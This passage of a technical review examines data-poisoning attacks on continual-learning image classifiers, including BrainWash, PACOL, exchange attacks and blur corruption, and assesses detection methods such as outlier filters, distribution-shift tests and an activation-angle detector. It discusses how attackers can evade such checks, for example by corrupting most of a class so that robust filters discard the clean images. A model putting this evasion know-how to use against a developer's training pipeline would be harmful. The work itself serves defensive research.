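| Cautious attack, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 24.4 | 34.9 |
| Reckless attack, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 27.1 | 26.9 |

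At the lower limit, random noise had almost no effect, so nearly all the harm came from the design of the noise. At the higher limit, random noise caused over two fifths as much extra forgetting as the reckless attack, and about as much as the reckless attack caused at the lower limit. An attacker who cannot optimise the noise can therefore compensate by making it stronger, but this also makes it more visible. Uniform noise within ±0.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.06, the same as severity 2 of Gaussian noise on CIFAR images. Uniform noise within ±0.3 has a standard deviation of about 0.17, well above that of severity 5.

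Some individual results differ from the averages. With the Riemannian Walk method on CIFAR-100, random noise at $\epsilon = 0.3$ caused 25.5 points of forgetting, the reckless attack caused 21.6, and the cautious attack caused 32.5. The reckless attack optimises for forgetting alone, so it should cause at least as much as the cautious one. The single-step approximation may explain the discrepancy, or the mismatch between the attacker's plain training and the victim's method.

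Abbasi and colleagues tried three general-purpose poisoning methods in the same setup, on CIFAR-100 with EWC:

| Poison in the last task | Forgetting of earlier tasks (points) | Accuracy on last task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 68.3 |
| DeepConfuse | 19.4 | 10.0 |
| Unlearnable Examples | 21.4 | 3.7 |
| MetaPoison | 22.9 | 35.3 |
| BrainWash | 29.1 | 25.5 |

None of the three was designed for continual learners. Unlearnable Examples, for instance, only aims to make a dataset useless for training. It still caused two thirds as much extra forgetting as BrainWash, which fits the finding that a badly spoiled task can make a learner forget earlier tasks even when the attack isn't designed to cause forgetting.

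BrainWash also works against replay. In a class-incremental test on CIFAR-100 with 1,000 stored images, it raised forgetting from 18.9 to 23.1 points with a standard replay method and from 9.8 to 16.6 with ER-ACE, a variant that reduces the bias towards new classes. When the attacker could read the stored images, forgetting rose to 27.7 and 17.0 points, respectively. Single-task blur, by contrast, left the other tasks almost unharmed when the network had a replay buffer. However, the BrainWash replay test lacks the random-noise control and uses half as many stored images as the blur experiments, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the optimised noise.

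### Natural images, stored exemplars and prompts

By contrast, the attack Wisdom and colleagues describe in *Mole Recruitment* (2023) alters no images. It finds natural images of one class that closely resemble another, and regroups the training data so that the network trains on too many of them together. An inspector would find nothing wrong with any single image or label. However, the attacker must know which images a network confuses, whereas blurring requires no such selection.

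Work after 2024 extended poisoning to other kinds of learner. Perla and colleagues (2025) studied black-box poisoning of methods that store exemplars. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in prompt-based learners. These learners keep a large pre-trained network fixed and learn only small sets of additional inputs, called prompts, as new tasks arrive. Freezing most of a system's weights does not rule out poisoning, because the prompts are still trained on the supplier's data.

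### Learning blockers

In an August 2026 paper, Kluss and Bunzel studied plasticity rather than forgetting. They use the term "learning blocker" for data that stops a network from learning a current or future task, and they designed six attacks that produce such data. They tested all six on CIFAR-10, split into ten tasks of one class each. The targets were iCaRL and ER-ACE, which replay stored images, and DER, which adds a new feature extractor for each task and freezes the old ones.

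Two of the attacks mislabel data by exchanging labels or images between tasks. Label-Exchange gives one task's images the label of a later task, for example by labelling pictures of a 2 as 9. Full-Tensor-Exchange keeps the label and replaces the images with those of a later task.

The other four attacks alter images using projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps that raise or lower a network's error while limiting the total change. Attraction pushes a copy of the network toward classifying one task's images as another task's class, and Repulsion does the reverse. The attacker alters the victim task itself in the Coincident versions, and only the task before it in the Preceding versions.

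| Attack | Accuracy on the victim task (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|
| Label-Exchange | Up to 40 per cent lower with DER; also much lower with the others, except for one class |
| Full-Tensor-Exchange | Higher for the first victim task with DER, then about unchanged; lower in some cases with the others |
| Attraction-Coincident | Near zero |
| Repulsion-Coincident | Near zero, with one exception |
| Attraction-Preceding | Unchanged with DER; slightly lower in five of eight cases with ER-ACE; higher in five of eight with iCaRL |
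| Repulsion-Preceding | Lower in four of eight cases with DER; mostly unchanged with ER-ACE; two clear rises and one clear fall with iCaRL |

The Coincident attacks had the largest effects, but they show only that a network learns a task badly from corrupted images of that task. The Preceding attacks properly test whether correctly labelled images can block the learning of a later, clean task, and their results are mixed. Repulsion-Preceding caused losses of up to 10 per cent, depending on the task, according to Kluss and Bunzel. Attraction-Preceding often helped iCaRL. The strong evidence for damage to a later clean task comes from the two exchange attacks, which lowered accuracy on that task by up to 62 and 60 per cent on MNIST with iCaRL.

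Kluss and Bunzel describe the altered images as hard for a person to notice. They limited the total change to 6, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. This allows an average change of about 0.11 across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is comparable to Gaussian noise at severity 5. Either the changes were much smaller than the limit, or some of the images were visibly noisy.

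The paper reports a total of 4,480 simulations, but the rows of its table add up to 4,500. Half of these are clean runs for comparison, and the 1,620 MNIST runs cover only the exchange attacks on one method. Each of the six attacks had 240 poisoned runs on CIFAR-10, ten for each combination of method and task.

### Competing claims to be first

Kluss and Bunzel write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had studied attacks on the plasticity of continual learners. More than a year earlier, in July 2025, Pawlak and colleagues had described their work as the first to investigate how poisoning affects future tasks and the first to show an attack that damages both stability and plasticity. Kluss and Bunzel cite four earlier studies for their statement that existing attacks all promote forgetting, but Pawlak and colleagues' paper is not one of the four.

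Pawlak and colleagues showed in 2025, before Kluss and Bunzel, that corrupting one task can harm later clean tasks, with losses of up to 13.7 points under half-class blur. Kluss and Bunzel can still claim a narrower contribution, because their attacker designs the poison to harm a particular future task, while Pawlak and colleagues' attacker knows nothing about later tasks and harms them without targeting them.

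A similar problem affects the history of attacks on stability. Kang and colleagues claimed in 2023 to have proposed the first poisoning attack that promotes catastrophic forgetting. But the clean-label attack that preceded PACOL had the same purpose and appeared in 2022, as did the preprint by Han and colleagues. Anyone citing one of these papers as the first of its kind should check which combination of goal, access and victim the claim covers.

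### What corruption gives up and what it gains

The table compares the main attacks with single-task corruption. The entries cover only each study's assumptions and tests, so an attack may also work on methods not listed in the last column.

| Attack | Attacker needs | Computation | Data changed | Labels | Visibility | Target | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-memory backdoor | Training data of later tasks; test images | Add a pattern | Some images in later tasks | Wrong | Imperceptible trigger in the 2022 version | Old-task images with the trigger | Regularisation, generative replay |
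| Label flipping | Data from the old task | None | 1–5% of two later tasks | Wrong | Images look out of place | One earlier task | EWC, SI, generative replay |
| PACOL | Data from the old task; weights or a substitute network | Match gradients | 1–5% of two later tasks | Correct | Faint noise | One earlier task | EWC, SI, generative replay |
| Han and colleagues | Weights; data of all tasks | Train a noise generator | All of one task | Correct | Noise up to 0.2 per pixel | One earlier task | EWC, SI |
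| Kang and colleagues | One task's data; similar classifier and generator | Train trigger networks | Small part of one task | Wrong | Small trigger, different in each image | The poisoned task, once it is over | Generative replay |
| BrainWash | Weights; data of the next task | Invert the model, then optimise noise | Usually all of one task | Correct | Noise up to 0.1 or 0.3 per pixel | All earlier tasks | Five regularisation methods, two replay methods |
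| Exchange attacks | One task's data; label or images of a later task | None | All of one task | Wrong in effect | Obvious mismatch | One later task | iCaRL, ER-ACE, DER |
| Attraction and Repulsion | Model and method; data of one or two tasks | Gradient steps on a copy | Just under half of one task | Correct | Slight, according to Kluss and Bunzel | The poisoned task or the next one | iCaRL, ER-ACE, DER, with mixed results |
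| Single-task corruption | Images of one task | Apply a standard filter | About 90% or more of each affected class | Correct | Easy to see at high severity | None | LwF, LwM; EWC in part |

An attacker who uses corruption cannot choose which tasks to harm. Han and colleagues' attacker can remove one task and leave the rest usable, while blur also harms earlier and later tasks, by amounts the attacker cannot predict or control. Corruption also requires altering more of the data. PACOL altered a few per cent of it, but blur loses nearly all its effect when a fifth of each affected class stays sharp. A buffer of clean images confines the damage from blur to the poisoned task, whereas BrainWash increased forgetting even with a buffer.

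An attacker who uses ordinary corruptions needs no model, no data from other tasks and no optimisation. A supplier can blur 5,000 small images on an ordinary laptop in seconds, without knowing what kind of network the developer trains. Several of the optimised attacks also work with a substitute network, but someone has to build it, and PACOL's attacker also needs images from the old task. A supplier who joins a project late may have neither the network nor the images.

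It is not known whether single-task blur or an optimised attack does more harm, because neither Pawlak and colleagues nor the studies in the table ran both on the same task sequence. Pawlak and colleagues compare attacks only by the access each one assumes. Published results can't safely be compared across these studies because the experiments differ. On Tiny ImageNet, uniform blur lowered LwF's accuracy on earlier tasks by 18.6 points immediately after the poisoned task. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, the reckless version of BrainWash lowered the accuracy of its five victims by an average of 22.5 points more than a clean last task did. However, the BrainWash victims were given the task each test image came from, used other methods and had learned 20 tasks, whereas the LwF network had learned only four at that point.

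A fair comparison would test blur, random noise and optimised noise on one class-incremental sequence, with the same victims and the same poisoned task. The three would be matched by how visible their changes are to a person, because a limit on each pixel's change treats blur and noise very differently. Adding two clean tasks after the poisoned one would also show whether optimised attacks on old tasks damage later ones. BrainWash could not measure this because it always poisoned the last task.

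## Why accuracy checks and data filters miss a corrupted task

Strong blur is much easier to detect than the faint noise of PACOL or BrainWash, but only if the developer looks at the images or measures something that blur changes. Many developers check only a new task's validation accuracy or run a filter for unusual samples, and a task with almost every image corrupted can pass both checks.

### Validation accuracy on the new task

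Developers usually split a new delivery into training and validation images, so both sets have the same corruption. High validation accuracy then means only that the network can classify other images like the ones it trained on.

Pawlak and colleagues tested this with LwF on CIFAR-100, poisoning the fourth task. They compared accuracy on validation images split from that task with accuracy on clean test images of the same classes. In the clean run the two were almost equal. In the poisoned runs, validation accuracy stayed at what they call a reasonable level, while clean test accuracy was much lower. They give the validation results only as a bar chart, but their tables include LwF's clean test accuracy on the poisoned task immediately after training on it, in per cent:

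| Dataset | Clean | BASE | BAIT | MULTIBASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.2 | 56.3 | 45.8 | not run |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.9 | 64.4 | 52.2 | 37.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 75.8 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 64.2 |

Some attacks can even raise validation accuracy, because the corruption narrows down the possible classes. In a ten-class CIFAR-100 task, a network that used only the corruption and guessed among the new classes that share it would classify 10 per cent of the validation images correctly under BASE, 20 under BAIT, 50 under MULTIBASE and 60 under MULTIBAIT. The MULTIBASE figure is higher than the 37.1 per cent that the real network achieved on clean test images.

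BASE offers no such shortcut, and blurred images are probably harder to classify, so validation accuracy might fall. To notice the fall, the developer would need to know what accuracy to expect, and Pawlak and colleagues point out that nobody knows this in advance for a new task. Their clean runs show how hard it is to guess. LwF was less accurate on two new CIFAR-10 classes than on ten new CIFAR-100 classes, and EWC scored 34.3 per cent on the CIFAR-10 classes and 82.3 per cent on the CIFAR-100 classes. Earlier tasks in the same sequence are a closer guide, but their classes may have been easier or harder.

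Testing the model on a small set of sharp images from another source would reveal the gap between validation accuracy and true accuracy. With 100 images, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points. If validation accuracy under BAIT on CIFAR-100 stayed near the clean run's 79 per cent, 100 images would be enough to distinguish it from the true 52 per cent. However, a gap can also appear without poisoning, for example if the two sources used different cameras.

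### Accuracy on earlier tasks

The developer could instead test the network on earlier tasks after each update. Pawlak and colleagues assume that the developer of an exemplar-free learner cannot do this because they have no earlier data. But an exemplar-free method only excludes old images from training, and the developer could still keep a few for testing. Ten images from each of the 70 classes before the poisoned CIFAR-100 task would take up about two megabytes, so lack of storage is a poor reason not to keep them. The test is impossible if privacy law or a contract requires the developer to delete every image.

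Even with old test images, a developer can't easily tell whether accuracy has fallen too far, because clean training also causes forgetting and there is no clean run of the same task for comparison. Some attacks also do not reduce accuracy on earlier tasks at first. On Tiny ImageNet, LwF's accuracy on earlier tasks immediately after the fourth task was 39.8 per cent in both the clean run and the MULTIBAIT run. A developer testing at that point would have found nothing wrong, yet the MULTIBAIT network finished the sequence 6.7 points below the clean one on the later tasks.

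### Outlier filters when most images are corrupted

Outlier filters remove samples that differ from the rest of the data, which works well against small numbers of extreme samples. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) tested four detectors on an attack against LASSO, a form of linear regression that also selects which features to use. The researchers mixed two attack points with 40 legitimate ones from each of three datasets: spam emails, credit applications and votes in the US Congress. Three of the detectors ranked the attack points as the most unusual on every dataset. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) also reports that filtering out outliers before training reduced the effect of optimised attacks on linear classifiers.

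In the LASSO test, the attack points made up less than 5 per cent of the data. One of the detectors, the isolation forest, splits the data at random and flags points as outliers if it can separate them in a few splits. It relies on outliers being rare. Pawlak and colleagues argue that most standard defences make the same assumption and therefore do not suit a learner that receives a whole task from one supplier.

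A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a filter gives each image $i$ a sharpness score $s_i$ and removes it if

$$|s_i - m| > 3 \cdot \text{MAD}, \qquad \text{MAD} = \text{median}_j\,|s_j - m|$$

where $m$ is the median score. Statisticians call such a rule robust, because a few extreme values hardly affect the median. The scores below are invented. Sharp images score around 50 and blurred ones around 12.

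| Blurred | Scores | $m$ | MAD | Range kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 12, 44, 46, 48, 49, 51, 52, 54, 56, 58 | 50 | 4 | 38 to 62 | The blurred image |
| 5 of 10 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 46, 48, 50, 52, 54 | 30 | 18.5 | −25.5 to 85.5 | Nothing |
| 8 of 10 | 9, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 50, 54 | 12 | 1.5 | 7.5 to 16.5 | Both sharp images |

When eight images are blurred, they set the median, and the filter deletes the sharp ones. This could make a weak attack stronger. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, leaving a fifth of each affected class sharp prevented most of the damage, and a filter like this one would remove those sharp images.

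A BAIT task pooled across its classes resembles the middle row. Developers commonly filter each class separately, however, and then no image stands out because every image in an affected class has the same fault. Under BASE, no image stands out whether the classes are pooled or filtered separately. A better robust estimator would not solve the problem, because a BASE delivery contains no information about how sharp its images should be.

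Frederickson and colleagues also mention a defence called reject on negative impact, which discards training samples that lower the model's accuracy on held-out data. If the held-out images have the same blur, blurred training images will tend to raise that accuracy, and the defence will keep them.

### Inspecting the images

Checking the labels does not help, since they are all correct. Poor image quality is a better clue. It does not prove an attack, but accidental faults can harm the network just as much. However, a developer who rejects every delivery of poor-quality images will lose data supplied in good faith, possibly including the only images available of a rare class.

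Pawlak and colleagues provide evidence that validation accuracy on the delivered data does not easily reveal the attack. They also make the broader claim that an attacker can poison an entire small task without the developer noticing immediately, but they did not test whether a person would notice the corruption or whether a measure of sharpness, noise or contrast would detect it. No published follow-up seems to have tried such checks on this attack either.

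These checks would probably work at high severity, because the attack needs to corrupt nearly every image of a class and even a small random sample would include some of them. If a reviewer opens 20 images from a BASE task, all 20 will be corrupted. With 20 images from a BAIT task, the chance of seeing no corrupted ones is about one in a million. If an attacker had altered only 3 per cent of the images, as in some of the PACOL experiments, a sample of 20 would miss them all more than half the time. The reviewer would still have to recognise the corruption, which may be hard with CIFAR images because they look coarse at 32 × 32 pixels even when sharp. Showing images from an earlier task alongside would help.

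Software can measure blur through the frequency spectrum, which separates an image's broad shapes from its fine detail. Blur multiplies the strength of a striped pattern with $f$ cycles per pixel by

$$H(f) = \sum_k g_k \cos(2\pi f k)$$

where $g_k$ are the blur's weights along one row, rescaled to add up to one. For the CIFAR presets, this leaves the following share of two fine patterns:

| Severity | Blur $\sigma$ (pixels) | Stripes repeating every 4 pixels | Stripes repeating every 2 pixels |
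|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 92% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 55% | 18% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 29% | 1% |

Corruption at severity 5 removes almost all of the finest detail, which should be easy to measure across hundreds of images, but the loss at severity 1 is small enough to be mistaken for ordinary variation.

Other corruptions leave equally simple traces. Lowering the contrast at severity 5 reduces the standard deviation of an image's pixel values to 15 per cent of the original. Pixelation at severity 5 makes 12 of the 31 pairs of neighbouring pixels in each row of a CIFAR image identical.

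Choosing a sharpness threshold is difficult because sharpness also depends on what a picture shows. Clouds have less fine detail than leopards, and averaging over more pictures of clouds does not change that. The developer therefore needs to know how much sharpness varies among clean classes, which requires storing only one number per class and no old images. Comparing whole tasks would give too few reference points. If clean tasks come in no particular order of sharpness, a clean fourth task has a one in four chance of being the least sharp so far. Comparing the fourth task's ten classes with the 70 earlier ones is much more informative, especially if all ten fall at the bottom of the range.

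BAIT may be easier to find this way than BASE, because it would blur five classes of a ten-class task and leave the other five sharp. The developer could notice that split without any record of earlier tasks.

An attacker who expects a sharpness check could add mild noise after blurring. The noise restores fine variation but not the lost detail, so a single sharpness score might look normal. The developer could measure noise separately, but nobody has tested blur combined with noise, or a check for both, in this setting.

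### Distribution-shift tests

A more general approach is to test whether the new images come from the same distribution as earlier ones. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best overall ran the images through an existing classifier and compared its output probabilities on old and new images. For each class, it used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

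$$Z = \sup_z |F_{old}(z) - F_{new}(z)|$$

The test raises an alarm if the smallest p-value across $K$ classes is below $0.05/K$. Dividing by $K$ limits false alarms from running many tests at once.

Rabanser and colleagues varied the strength of the change, the share of images it affected and the number of new images. The table shows the percentage of changes this test detected. The rows for noise show averages over the three shares, and the rows for shares show averages over all the types of change they tried, including rotation, adversarial noise and missing classes.

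| Change | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 1$ | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 10$ | 13 | 23 | 37 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 100$ | 63 | 87 | 100 |
| 10% of images affected | 25 | 54 | 66 |
| 50% of images affected | 53 | 72 | 85 |
| 100% of images affected | 64 | 84 | 86 |

Outlier detection may work better when only a tenth of the images are abnormal. Shift tests do best when most images have changed, which is when outlier filters fail. BASE affects all the images in a task and BAIT affects half, so on this evidence BASE should be somewhat easier to detect.

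The test did worse on noise. At $\sigma = 10$, it missed most changes on average even with 10,000 images, although this average includes cases where only a tenth of the images were affected. If the noise levels use the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, $\sigma = 10$ is about severity 1 of the benchmark's Gaussian noise for CIFAR images, which rises to about $\sigma = 25$ at severity 5.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the comparison, including a simpler test that compares each pixel's distribution separately. For Gaussian noise, the test's median p-value fell below 0.05 at sample sizes from 50 images when all of them were noisy, from 200 when half were, and only at 10,000 when a tenth were. These medians pool both datasets and all three noise levels. Neither study tested blur, lower contrast, pixelation or JPEG compression. Blur averages neighbouring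 pixels, which often have similar values, so it may change each pixel's distribution much less than noise does.

False alarms are a more serious problem in class-incremental learning, where every clean task brings new classes and so changes the data distribution. When Rabanser and colleagues drew all the new images from one class and rotated, shifted or zoomed some of them, their best test raised an alarm every time it was given 20 or more images. It would probably raise one for most clean tasks in a class-incremental sequence too. A useful test for this setting has to compare properties that depend little on the class, such as noise level, and check whether a new task differs from earlier clean tasks more than they differ from each other.

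Shift tests can also detect real differences that do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but judged it harmless. Pullu and colleagues found a more extreme case when they added artificial changes to a table of 137.5 million rows from an online shop. Three of their five tests raised alarms in 98 to 100 per cent of the unchanged stretches of data. The other two had false alarm rates of 3.2 and 10.0 per cent, but detected only 40.2 and 48.2 per cent of the changed stretches. These rates do not carry over to images, because the data was tabular and the changes affected labels, but they are a reason to try a test's default threshold on clean data before using it.

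Rabanser and colleagues also say they do not offer their method as a defence against worst-case attackers. Reducing an image to a few numbers discards information, and the method cannot detect changes in the discarded part.

### Attack strength and detectability

An attacker who wants to avoid these checks can weaken the corruption, at a cost in damage. Frederickson and colleagues describe this as a continuum from weak attacks that are hard to detect to strong ones that are easy to detect. They wrote the compromise into the attacker's objective:

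$$\max_{x_c}\; W(x_c) - \phi\,\Lambda(x_c)$$

Here $x_c$ is the attack point, $W$ is the damage it does, $\Lambda$ measures how much it looks like an outlier, and $\phi$ sets how much the attacker cares about being caught. In the experiments, $\Lambda$ was infinite if the point lay further than a chosen distance from its nearest neighbour in the data, and zero otherwise.

On a small artificial dataset of 50 clean points, one unrestricted attack point lowered a classifier's accuracy from 96.1 to 87.8 per cent. When the developer removed points that lay too far from their neighbours, the attacker had to keep the point closer to the others, and accuracy fell only to about 94 per cent. On the three real datasets, stronger attack points generally received higher outlier scores. Restricted points usually did not rank as the most unusual, so they would probably have passed a filter. But a filter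 strict enough to block most attacks will also reject legitimate data that has drifted from the old distribution.

Pawlak and colleagues apply the idea to severity and suggest that a milder corruption does less damage but is less likely to be detected. They measured the damage at each severity but not the chance of detection. The placements below combine their damage results for LwF on CIFAR-100 with an inference about the likely effect on an image-quality check.

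| Attack | Damage to other tasks | Within the delivery | Compared with earlier classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASE, high severity | Large | Uniform | All classes abnormal |
| BAIT, high severity | Large | Two distinct groups of classes | Half the classes abnormal |
| BAIT, high severity, a fifth of each affected class left sharp | Small | Mixed quality within classes | Half the classes abnormal |
| BAIT, severity 1 | About none | Slight difference between groups | Close to normal |

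Severity is therefore the attacker's only useful control. Leaving some images sharp would make the attack much less damaging and hide little, since the average image quality of each affected class would still be low. The choice between BASE and BAIT depends on what the developer checks. BAIT alters half as many images, which makes it harder to detect with a test on the whole task, but it creates a contrast between classes that BASE avoids. If the developer keeps no record of earlier tasks, BASE may be harder to find than BAIT by looking at the images, although BAIT is harder to find with detectors that inspect the trained network.

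It is unclear whether any severity is both harmful and hard to notice. The middle severities are the most likely candidates, because blur at severity 3 still leaves about half the strength of stripes that repeat every four pixels. A tester could find out by running a sharpness check on clean tasks and on BASE and BAIT tasks at all five severities, with the threshold set to flag, for example, one clean task in twenty. Plotting the detection rate against the accuracy lost on other tasks would show how much damage an attacker can do without being flagged. The test should also include tasks from honest suppliers with poor cameras, because they limit how strict the threshold can be.

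## Detecting a poisoned task from changes in the network

A developer who has no sharp images of the new classes and no record of earlier deliveries can still compare the network before and after it learns a task. Pawlak and colleagues measure how much a task changes the network's internal responses. Hu and Duan compare the changes that two consecutive tasks make to the network's weights. Only Pawlak and colleagues tested their detector on ordinary image corruptions. Hu and Duan offer a mathematical guarantee, but for a much simpler kind of model.

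### The activation-angle detector

The developer saves a copy of the network before each task and then trains as usual. Afterwards, they run the task's images through both the saved copy and the trained network and record the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. Averaging these over the images gives one vector per layer for each copy. The distance between the two vectors measures how far training moved the average response of layer $l$:

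$$v_l = \left\lVert \bar{a}_l^{\,after} - \bar{a}_l^{\,before} \right\rVert_2$$

The detector adds the distances up layer by layer, so that $c_l = v_1 + \dots + v_l$, and plots the running total against the layer number. A straight line from the first point to the last makes an angle with the horizontal axis. If each layer takes up one unit of that axis and the network has $L$ layers, the angle is

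$$\alpha = \arctan\left(\frac{c_L - c_1}{L - 1}\right)$$

The table works this out for two tasks in an invented network with four layers.

| | Distances $v_1$ to $v_4$ | Running totals $c_1$ to $c_4$ | Slope | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early clean task | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 | 1.2 / 3 = 0.4 | 22° |
| Later task | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 | 0.3, 0.8, 1.6, 2.7 | 2.4 / 3 = 0.8 | 39° |

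The developer sets the threshold at the angle of an early task they trust and raises an alarm for any later task with a larger angle. In this example, the later task would trigger an alarm.

The method does not need the running total. The difference $c_L - c_1$ is the sum of all the distances except the first, so the slope is their average. The change in the first layer and the order of the remaining layers do not affect it.

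The angle also depends on the scale of the plot's horizontal axis. If the axis ran from 0 to 1 regardless of the number of layers, the same two tasks would have angles of 50 and 67 degrees. They would still rank in the same order, so a threshold equal to the largest clean angle would raise the same alarms. A threshold set a fixed number of degrees above or below that angle could raise different ones. A threshold in degrees is valid only for the network and axis on which the developer measured it.

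Pawlak and colleagues report that the running total rises faster on poisoned tasks but do not explain why. Batch normalisation may be part of the reason. The saved copy normalises blurred images with statistics from sharp ones, while the trained network uses statistics from the blurred task, so their average activations would differ even if the weights had hardly changed. If so, an unpoisoned task with images from a badly focused camera would also trigger the alarm.

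### Activations or weights

Pawlak and colleagues call their method detection with task vectors. Their text defines a task vector in the usual way, as the difference between a network's weights before and after it learns a task, but their detection algorithm subtracts average activations instead. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on merging models, also uses the term for a difference in weights.

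Subtracting weights, as the definition describes, gives a different detector from the algorithm, which compares activations. Unlike a weight difference, an activation difference depends on which images one feeds the network afterwards. The published detection rates apply to the algorithm, so anyone relying on them should compare activations and check the details against the published code.

### Choosing the threshold

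In the evaluation on CIFAR-100, the trusted task was the second one. The first has 50 classes, and Pawlak and colleagues wanted a task of the same size as the later ones, which have ten. They measured the clean angle several times with different random seeds and tried five ways of turning the results into a threshold:

- the largest clean angle
- the largest angle plus the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values
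- the largest angle minus the interquartile range
- the 90th percentile
- the 75th percentile

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

Repeating one task with different seeds shows how much the angle varies with chance in training. It gives little information about how much the angle varies between clean tasks with different classes, which determines the false alarm rate. A developer with several trusted tasks of the same size could measure this variation directly. If the developer has only one trusted task, a poor choice affects every later decision. If someone had already corrupted that task, the threshold would probably be too high to catch similar attacks.

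### Detection rates

Pawlak and colleagues tested the detector with LwF, using Gaussian blur on the fourth task. The table gives the share of attacks it caught and the share of clean tasks it wrongly flagged. The false alarm rate in the top row is calculated from the total accuracy for BASE.

| Threshold | BASE attacks caught | BAIT attacks caught | Clean tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest angle plus interquartile range | 80% | 20% | 0% |
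| Largest angle | 80% | 60% | 2.2% |
| 90th percentile | 85% | 70% | 2.2% |
| Largest angle minus interquartile range | 95% | 70% | 8.9% |
| 75th percentile | 95% | 80% | 20.0% |

The 90th percentile gave the best results overall, catching 85 per cent of BASE attacks and 70 per cent of BAIT attacks. Pawlak and colleagues chose it after comparing the five rules on the same tasks they used to report its accuracy, so it may do slightly worse on new tasks.

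Pawlak and colleagues suggest that BAIT is harder to detect because it corrupts only half the classes. Averaging over the whole task would make it harder to detect. If training moves a layer's response by 1.0 on blurred images and by 0.2 in the same direction on sharp ones, the average moves by 1.0 under BASE and 0.6 under BAIT. If the responses moved in opposite directions, the changes would partly cancel. Computing the angle separately for each class might avoid this problem, but Pawlak and colleagues did not try it.

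The tables also omit the MULTI variants, other datasets and other learning methods, and they do not show how detection changes with severity. An attacker who wanted to stay below the threshold would probably lower the severity, so the missing severity results matter most.

### The number of tasks in the evaluation

Pawlak and colleagues write that 92 per cent of the tasks in the evaluation were clean and 8 per cent were poisoned, because attacks should be rare in practice. Their results do not fit that split. With the 90th percentile and BAIT, the detector was right on 97.8 per cent of clean tasks, 70.0 per cent of poisoned ones and 89.2 per cent overall. If $s$ is the share of poisoned tasks, then

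$$97.8\,(1 - s) + 70.0\,s = 89.2$$

which gives $s \approx 0.31$. With only 8 per cent poisoned, the overall figure would have been 95.6.

The smallest numbers that fit are 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones. The detector would then have been right on 44 of the 45 clean tasks and 14 of the 20 poisoned ones, or 58 out of 65, which is 89.2 per cent. The same counts also reproduce the published F1 scores for four of the five thresholds. F1 combines the two kinds of error:

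$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of attacks missed. For BAIT at the 90th percentile it is $28/(28 + 1 + 6) = 0.80$, as published.

The exception is the highest threshold, where the F1 scores do not match the other columns. For BASE, the counts give 0.89, but the published score is 0.86. For BAIT, catching 4 of 20 attacks without a false alarm gives 0.33, but the published score is 0.10. Even false alarms on all 45 clean tasks would not lower the score to 0.10, so the BAIT detection count, the published score, or both must be wrong.

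The stated split may describe part of the evaluation. Forty-five clean tasks and four poisoned ones would be 92 and 8 per cent, so the 20 poisoned tasks could be five groups of four, though this is a guess. The accuracies in the tables still come from a set in which almost a third of the tasks were poisoned.

### How many alarms would be right

The share of poisoned tasks matters because it determines how far a developer can trust an alarm. If a share $s$ of tasks is poisoned, the detector catches a share $d$ of them and it flags a share $f$ of clean tasks, then the proportion of alarms that are right is

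$$\frac{s\,d}{s\,d + (1 - s)\,f}$$

For BAIT at the 90th percentile with 8 per cent of tasks poisoned, this is $0.056 / (0.056 + 0.0204)$, or about 73 per cent. The table applies the formula to 1,000 tasks, 80 of them poisoned.

| Threshold | False alarms | BASE caught | BASE alarms that are right | BAIT caught | BAIT alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest angle | 20 | 64 | 76% | 48 | 70% |
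| 90th percentile | 20 | 68 | 77% | 56 | 73% |
| Largest angle minus interquartile range | 82 | 76 | 48% | 56 | 41% |
| 75th percentile | 184 | 76 | 29% | 64 | 26% |

Lowering the threshold from the 90th to the 75th percentile would catch eight more BAIT attacks but raise 164 more false alarms. In the evaluation, 16 of the 25 BAIT alarms at the 75th percentile (64 per cent) were correct, but this threshold would do much worse in the intended setting, where a smaller share of tasks is poisoned. If only 1 per cent of tasks were poisoned, 24 per cent of BAIT alarms would be correct at the 90th percentile and 4 per cent at the 75th.

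Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a detector for the same reason. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 69 per cent of the evaluation's tasks, and on 92 per cent if 8 per cent of tasks were poisoned.

These figures depend on the false alarm rate, which at the 90th percentile is estimated from a single error in 45 clean tasks. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from under 0.1 to about 12 per cent. Within that range, the share of BAIT alarms that are correct could be from about 34 to 99 per cent, even if the detection rate and the share of poisoned tasks were known exactly. The detection rate is uncertain too, since the difference between catching 60 and 70 per cent of BAIT attacks is two tasks. The confidence interval also treats the clean tasks as independent, although they all come from the same 100 classes.

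A larger evaluation would need several hundred clean tasks. Some of these would need to follow an attack the detector missed, because a network that has just learned from blurred images may have to change a lot to learn from sharp ones, and the detector could then flag the clean task.

### Which attacks are defensible in theory

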